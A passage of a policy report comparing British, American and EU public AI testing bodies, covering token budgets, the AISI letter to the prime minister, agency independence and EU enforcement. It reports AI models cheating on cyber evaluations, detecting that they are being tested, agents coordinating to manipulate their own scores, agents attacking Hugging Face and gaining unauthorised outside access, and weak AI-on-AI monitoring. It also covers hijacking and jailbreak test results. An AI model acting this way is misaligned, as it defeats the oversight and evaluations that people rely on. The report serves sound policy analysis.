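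AISI found this effect in its real data. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the models' time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days, against 67 to 91 days at a lower budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks. These doubling times shouldn't be compared with the February estimate, which covers different models. Because a doubling time depends partly on the tester's token budget, ministers need to be told both figures.

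The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the latest models succeeded so often on its short tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. The cap also kept the measurements comparable, but it made the models look weaker. On longer simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably still improve beyond that.

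Running seventy tasks five times each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, uses at most 875 million tokens per model. Raising the limit to 50 million increases the maximum to 17.5 billion. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost at most about $4,400 with the lower limit and $87,500 with the higher one. AISI can afford that, though perhaps not for every model, every subject and every change of safeguards. A university group or a small country's institute might not be able to afford it even once. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which should reduce the cost somewhat.

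Longer attempts also leave longer records, and staff have to read at least some of them because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A law that requires testing without stating a budget therefore rewards developers who spend little on it. A regulator could instead ask for scores at several budgets, which would show whether performance was still rising when the tester stopped.

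### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest case of AISI's evidence reaching the top of government is the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It discusses how AI systems increasingly carry out AI research and development themselves. The government published the letter the next day, and the institute published an explanation for general readers alongside it.

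The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no human intervention. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI, and AI could then improve faster than people can measure its capabilities and develop safeguards. The primer presents this forecast as uncertain, because people still set research priorities and progress could slow down as well as speed up.

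The letter's main figures appear in two press accounts, ai-monitor's German summary *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) and Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). The figures come from rather different sources.

| Figure | Who produced it | What a second check would need |
|---|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five | AISI | The models and a comparable set of tasks |
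| GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was under test in 85% of runs, although testers had disguised the tests | AISI | The model and the test records |
| An OpenAI researcher directs on average almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day early in the year | OpenAI | OpenAI's work logs and its way of counting agent time |
| OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of these research tasks, which take several hours, without human help | OpenAI | The tasks and the standard for success |
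| AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development | Anthropic | Anthropic's work records and a second set of ratings |
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using internal company data | The evidence that Anthropic redacted |

AISI's own tests show what models can do and how they behave when examined. They provide very little evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, which was the letter's main concern. That evidence has to come from the companies' internal records of who did which work and how long it took.

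METR's estimate is the closest thing to an outside check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The low end would mean AI research is only somewhat faster, but no government has planned for the speed at the high end. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

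The company figures have some value even though they come from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things, and both found a steep rise within the year. As Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic also said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Companies risk legal penalties if they mislead investors in such a filing, so some of the better evidence British ministers had about AI came from a disclosure made under American securities law.

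Other figures in the letter concern oversight. Around 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at roughly 50 of those, or one in 2,000. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. ai-monitor does not make clear who ran that last test. The result matters for any law that would count monitoring of AI by AI as adequate oversight, because the monitor missed more violations when it had more information.

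The letter also described the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them then attacked the platform. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

So AISI, which had no product to sell, could assemble and judge the evidence and explain it to ministers. But it still depended on OpenAI, Anthropic and METR for the most important evidence.

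### From findings to decisions

AISI's findings had influenced ministers before. In April 2026 the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin notes in *Government publishes open letter to businesses* that they relied on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The ministers responded quickly, publishing their letter in the same month as AISI's evaluation.

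The November letter had larger effects. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, and said that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office set out what would follow:

- Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year, will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.
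- AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
- Other countries will be able to draw on AISI's expertise, and companies can ask it to evaluate their models.

The proposed compact has four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to detect and stop it when it does not. The second is that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth, that the public should have confidence in AI as a force for good, is an aspiration and would be hard to put into a treaty. A statute could require something close to the second and third, which address the gaps the letter exposed in what companies disclose and who can check it.

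AISI was only partly responsible for this. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had just forced the government to address the subject, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI. According to Woollacott, the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the weekend before the hearing. Events had already made a speech necessary, and the letter probably gave the prime minister numbers and a vocabulary for it.

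None of the four steps binds a company yet. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that the Manchester summit is not until next November and that the prime minister's timetable could shift. Models might improve a great deal before then, according to the letter's figures.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues that the promise was based on hypothetical abilities at the time, and that Mythos, which uncovered thousands of new security flaws, has since made it concrete. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack, and whether the rules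 for reporting such incidents were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The argument against relying on companies' agreement is that AISI's most valuable work depends on early access, which a company is most likely to refuse when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result. A legislature also learns little from voluntary tests about the developers who decline them.

Defenders reply that AISI has obtained more by agreement than most regulators get. It has had access to models before launch and with safeguards off, and has seen how companies develop them. If the same information could lead to a fine, developers might hand over only the legal minimum, through lawyers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as their models advance, while it balances cooperation against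 growing calls for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Burnham has to weigh domestic priorities against what Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) call a "sharpening geopolitical environment".

That argument was stronger before September 2026, when agreement began to fail with at least one major developer. It also leaves out a middle option, in which Parliament could require a minimum, such as notice of a new frontier model, access for a fixed period before release and prompt incident reports, and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. ai-monitor stresses that companies spend months using their most capable models internally to build the next generation. Duties that began only at release would not cover those months. Britain would also find it difficult to enforce a power to inspect models that an American company runs only on its own computers in America.

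Critics also worry that AISI and its political backers are too close to the industry. Sunak, who founded the institute, has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that the official committee that vets such appointments agreed he had made many decisions in office affecting the AI sector. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

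Neither Sunak nor Clifford runs AISI, and the institute's recent publications do not suggest that AI companies have captured it. It named Mythos 5 as the source of most of the harmful actions in AISI's own incident, and reported that OpenAI's new model behaved worse than the old ones. A subtler risk is that AISI could choose not to run some tests, or soften findings to keep its access, and outsiders cannot count how often either happens.

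AISI's remit has drawn criticism since its name changed. Its research areas include cyber misuse, control of AI systems and AI's influence on people, but not discrimination, so a committee writing rules for AI in recruitment would find little useful research there. Although the remit narrowed, since 2025 the institute has also studied how chatbots inform voters, how flattering models are, and whether AI makes office workers more productive.

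AISI's most practical weakness for a legislature may be that it works for ministers. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. Anyone can read AISI's published studies, but members of Parliament depend on the executive's goodwill to question its researchers.

In early December 2026 Britain still has no frontier AI statute, and the government's response to the letter does not promise one. The government does promise to pass a bill on cyber security and resilience, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its description of the bill includes nothing that would give AISI access to models. AISI moved closer to writing rules in October, when it issued technical guidance on how companies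 should train and evaluate frontier models. The guidance, which Daws (2026) describes in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, is not binding on developers.

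## Can a research centre inside government stay independent? The United States

Unlike Britain's institute, which has a settled name and two directors, its American counterpart has had three names in three years and has no permanent head. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, which tested face-recognition systems in 2019. Congress has never passed an act establishing the centre. The executive created it and can rename, redirect or close it, so its independence depends largely on the restraint of whoever is in office.

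### Three names, and a changing job

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The institute was to write testing guidelines, evaluate models and study risks ranging from biological weapons to faked images.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. It would also examine foreign adversaries' models and oppose foreign rules that the department considered burdensome to American companies. As in Britain, the center kept its security work but lost most of its work on broader social harms.

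The centre's third name came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By mid-October the press was using the centre's present name.

The 2027 budget request is a better guide to the centre's job than any of its names. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists two sets of aims for the extra money. The centre would lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber and biological threats. It would also help speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". These aims can conflict, because a legislator can use a bad test result for an American model that an official trying to sell American AI would rather not have. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it was similarly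 responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

### What the centre tested and published

Like AISI, the centre gets access to unreleased models by agreement. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. It tested OpenAI's o1 with AISI that year, and the two institutes published the results. The model solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a modest gap on a small set.

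Both companies kept working with the centre after the change of administration. In 2025 its testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

Anyone drafting a testing requirement should probably read the centre's technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). AI agents read emails, web pages and files, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. To measure this danger, testers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, plant a malicious instruction in something it has to read, and count how often the agent follows it. When the centre tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers then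 wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those worked 81% of the time. If a law only required developers to test for hijacking, a developer could comply by reporting either figure.

Hijacking was also part of the centre's best-known study, its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. The centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre could run them on its own computers without asking the company. It found that:

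- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.
- When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models complied with 8%.
- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.
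- GPT-5-mini cost about 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The security gaps are too large to be noise. But common jailbreaks are the attacks that American developers are most likely to have trained their models to resist, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how those models would withstand a determined attacker. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The political test covered only one government's narratives, so it could not have detected a slant towards anyone else's.

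The administration had asked for this kind of study in its AI Action Plan two months earlier, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the measurements wrong, but the choice of question can bias even a well-run study, as it can in company-sponsored drug trials. A government that wants favourable results for American AI can get many of them by asking its laboratory to test Chinese models.

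### Ten million dollars, or twenty, or a hundred

Congress funds a federal programme in two steps. An authorising act creates the programme and sets how much money Congress may give it. An appropriation act then provides the money. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, and appropriators often provide less than the authorised sum. They can also fund something that has no authorising act of its own, which is how the centre has survived so far.

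The money for fiscal 2026 came from a spending act that Trump signed on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The statement accompanying the act, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's research on AI, and from this "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, which has no guaranteed minimum. Congress had also allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, and the cost of a thorough test has risen steeply since then.

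The administration has requested more money for the centre. Gates and Szakal put its current funding at $11.0 million, slightly above the congressional figure, and the 2027 request at $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the centre's funding would rise from about 1.3% of the laboratory total to 3.8%. That increase is hard to reconcile with the view that the White House is simply trying to underfund the centre.

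In early December, more than two months into the fiscal year, Congress has still not settled the centre's 2027 budget. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. Federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

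The House Science Committee approved the authorising bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

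The bill lets the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew that one too. The limit may matter as much as the centre's budget, because the centre competes with AI companies for the same people.

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page for science legislation, lists the committee vote as the bill's latest action. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) describes a similar bill, endorsed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The same committee approved that bill in September 2024, but it never became law. The 2024 bill referred to evaluating the "robustness, resilience,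 and safety" of AI systems. The stated purpose of the 2026 bill mentions evaluation but omits those three words.

Other proposals would also establish the centre in law. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 269-page draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would do so and have the centre certify private auditors of the largest developers. Obernolte is working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a framework that would combine a statute for the centre with one for the National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for academics, and would also override many state AI laws. Such a package could help the centre's statute pass Congress or cause it to fail, because overriding state laws is far more contentious than funding a laboratory.

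### Towards the White House

The centre's position became less secure during 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, describes how the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

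Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more specific account from The Information, a technology news site, on 12 October. Three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people deciding AI policy.

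That explanation is plausible. The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, which the White House chose not to publish in August. Such testing involves intelligence and cyber agencies, and a small unit inside a standards institute can't easily get them to cooperate. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House did not simply seize it. In October, Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. Once he and a new "Super Intelligence Force" were in place, the centre's role was bound to be questioned.

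Neither account contains evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But coordination doesn't explain why the publications stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its confidential testing is honest or leaves out awkward results.

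The timing makes this worse, because in September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. The centre is the obvious body to do this, and Congress would most naturally learn the results from its reports.

### Five protections

The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the law gives it very little independence. Governments have five fairly standard ways to protect a research body that they pay for:

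- A mandate in statute means that only the legislature can abolish the body or change its basic job.
- A head with a fixed term can deliver bad news without expecting to be out of work the next morning.
- A separate budget line stops the parent department from quietly spending the body's money on something else.
- A right to publish lets a minister dispute a finding but not bury it.
- A duty to report to the legislature puts the body's work in front of people who do not answer to the executive.

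The table shows how these protections apply to the centre now and how they would apply under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). For comparison, the last column covers the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents.

| Protection | The centre in December 2026 | The centre under H.R. 9363 | NTSB |
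|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in statute | None | Yes, for five years | Yes, with no end date |
| Head with a fixed term | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Director named by the commerce secretary, with no set term | Five members with five-year terms |
| Separate budget line | No, only a share of NIST's AI money | $20 million a year authorised, to the commerce secretary | Yes |
| Right to publish | None, and publication has stopped | Director may publish evaluations | Must publish its accident reports |
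| Reporting to the legislature | No standing duty | Yearly report from the commerce secretary | Yearly report from the board |

The centre has none of the five today. The bill would give it a proper mandate and weak versions of most of the others. The publication clause leaves the decision to the director rather than the secretary, but a director without a fixed term presumably keeps the job only as long as the secretary is content, which weakens the director's freedom to publish. The yearly report has a similar weakness because the secretary writes it. It must cover the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps and any worrying new capabilities, but need not include the evaluations.

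The act, and the mandate with it, would expire five years after becoming law. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, only about two months into the last of the six fiscal years for which it authorises money.

Another clause matters more to the centre's value as a source of evidence for lawmaking. Information that a company gives the centre could not become public without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The clause is meant to keep companies candid, as AISI's defenders argue that voluntary access does. But if the centre learned from a developer's own records that a safeguard fails in a certain way, a state regulator that found out could not act on that knowledge against the developer. Congress could still pass a new law if someone told it about the problem.

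The committee did improve the bill in one respect when it adopted, by voice vote, an amendment from the Democrat George Whitesides that directs the centre to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. AISI's letter to the British prime minister dealt with the same subject five months later.

### How Congress freed the crash investigators

The NTSB began in roughly the position the centre is in now. Congress created it in 1967 and attached it to the new Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the board often had to criticise a sister agency.

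In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed safely, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA relied on an informal understanding with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation from April 1975. Congress declared that no agency could do the board's work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department". No more than three of the five members may belong to one party, and the law lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the board sends a budget request to the president, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other agency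 may insist on vetting its testimony.

Like the board, the centre proposed in H.R. 9363 could not make rules. But the transportation secretary must respond formally to the board's recommendations within 90 days, which makes them harder to ignore than they were in 1972. The bill would not require recipients of the centre's assessments to respond. Current law shields companies from people suing for damages, who cannot use the board's reports as evidence, but lets regulators act on the reports freely. H.R. 9363 would instead shield companies from regulators.

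AI testers might also draw on industry's knowledge the way the board does. It invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute engineers to an investigation, because nobody else knows the aircraft so well. Its own staff write the analysis, and the companies' lawyers and insurers may not take part. Critics object that a manufacturer may have billions at stake in the outcome, but the board decides what goes in the report.

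The comparison is limited because the board can examine the wreckage of a crash and subpoena whatever else it needs. The centre mostly works on models before anything has gone wrong, and their owners can refuse it access. Even if the centre were fully independent, it would still need OpenAI and Anthropic to give it access to their models.

Legal protections such as a fixed term may not keep an official in the job either. Alvin Brown, the board's vice-chair, sued after Trump removed him in May 2025, before his term had ended. A fixed term still makes a dismissal more conspicuous and gives the person dismissed an argument to make in court.

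### The case for being close to the president

The Associated Press reports that some people see the move towards the White House as good for the centre, because proximity to Trump could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since an independent body can be easy to ignore, as the board was in 1972. A centre that has the president's attention may get a dangerous model delayed with one phone call, before an independent agency has finished its report.

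Britain offers some support for this, since AISI's letter helped to produce a Cabinet committee within days. Even H.R. 9363 seems to reflect the view that access matters. It would give the centre's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to OSTP and the National Security Council.

The argument about money is weaker. OSTP's budget is $8 million a year (House Science Committee, 2026), less than the centre's. Kratsios can offer the centre attention and more influence in budget negotiations, but Congress still has to provide the funds, and it may give less to a centre that won't show it any results.

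A research centre can have the president's ear without being under the president's control. The British government published AISI's letter, so members of Parliament could read the same figures as the prime minister. The American arrangement has so far given the White House the centre's advice but given Congress nothing new to read. That may be enough for a president making a decision this week, but it leaves a legislature trying to write a law little better off than if there were no public research.

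Congress could fix much of this with small changes to the bill. It could require the director to publish evaluations, with an exception for details that would help an attacker and a time limit on any delay. It could also have the director send the yearly report instead of the secretary, and give the director a fixed term. None of these changes would cost much or stop the centre from briefing the White House.

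Full separation on the board's model would be riskier. The bill allows the secretary to study moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. A separate agency would need its own lawyers, recruiters and secure computers, and would lose daily contact with NIST's measurement scientists. Those overheads might take up a good part of the money for testing if the budget were $10 million or even $20 million a year. Separation would be much easier to defend at the $100 million Obernolte proposed.

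## What changes when researchers work for an enforcer? The European Union

AISI and its American counterpart can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The European Union has instead put testers inside the AI Office, which has statutory powers. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The office can therefore require evidence that other public researchers have to request, but companies may volunteer less information to it.

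### An office, a science service and a panel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, covers innovation and adoption as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office therefore has some of the same conflict as CAISSI between promoting AI and checking it.

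The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's science service, and it can't fine anyone. Since 2023 it has hosted the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose researchers study large online platforms for the officials who enforce the EU's platform rules. The AI Office can use the centre's scientists similarly, for example to work out how to classify and evaluate models. These scientists are further from enforcement than the office's own testers, though both groups answer to the Commission.

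A scientific panel of independent experts advises on how to classify and evaluate AI models, and it can warn the AI Office about a dangerous one. The European Commission set the panel's rules in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, and appointed its members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

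Panel members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules limit influence from companies fairly well but do less to limit influence from the Commission, which selects the experts for renewable two-year terms. A member who hopes for a second term therefore has some reason not to annoy the Commission.

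### From a suspicion to a fine

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for instance through cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Suppose members of the panel notice that a newly released model of this kind is far better at planning cyber-attacks than the developer's published tests suggest.

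The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to *Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. It must set out the facts and its reasoning. The Commission may then use its powers, after informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't have to. The office can also act without an alert.

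Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can then request the documentation that the Act already obliges the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. When the panel needs information for its own work, it can ask the Commission to send such a request.

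The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model to check compliance when the information gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The office must consult the Board first. It can demand access through an API, the channel by which software sends requests to a model, or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

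This power lets the office investigate models, but doesn't guarantee that it can test every model before release. When AISI's agreements work, AISI sees models earlier than the office does.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

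The European Commission can enforce each of these steps with fines. According to its *Article 101*, a developer that deliberately or negligently withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure may have to pay up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

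### A year of duties without penalties

The duties on developers began a year before anyone could enforce them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the current dates, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* adds the grace period for older models.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | What the 2026 amendment changed |
|---|---|---|
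| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Nothing in the dates |
| Rules on the AI Office and scientific panel | 2 August 2025 | Added a duty to give the office adequate resources |
| Alerts, information requests, evaluations and measures | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| Fines on model developers | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| AI Office powers over certain AI products | 2 August 2026 | Wider remit, with detailed rules on inspections and penalties |

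The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted it in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It left the office's powers over models unchanged but expanded its powers over products. The office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. For these systems, it can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply.

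A developer's product can therefore give inspectors a right of entry that the rules on models do not. But that right stops at the EU's borders, and most leading developers do their main research in the United States.

### What the AI Office has asked for

During the year without penalties, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the office's approach in that period "very cooperative". He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

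The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The office titled each letter a "simple request for information". Under the amended rules for AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 gives model providers no such option, and they "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. A developer that declined to answer because of the title would be taking a risk.

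The office soon had a harder case, involving the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a recent Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says the office sent both companies requests about these incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August batch or a second round. Either way, the office could demand more when the voluntary account fell short, whereas AISI could not when Anthropic refused it access.

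Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. It may not cover an agent that escapes during a company's own tests in America. Coverage could depend on which versions of the models were on sale in Europe, but the Commission would not say which were, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

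The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had never before raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. So far, it is known to have used only the mildest of its powers, requests for information.

### A technical fact written into law

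The EU needed a test for systemic risk that officials could apply without months of research. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reports that in 2024 reaching that level cost tens of millions of euros and only a handful of companies made such models. Developers can contest the presumption by showing from a model's capabilities that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

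The usual rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction, and then about four more to calculate how each parameter should change.

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

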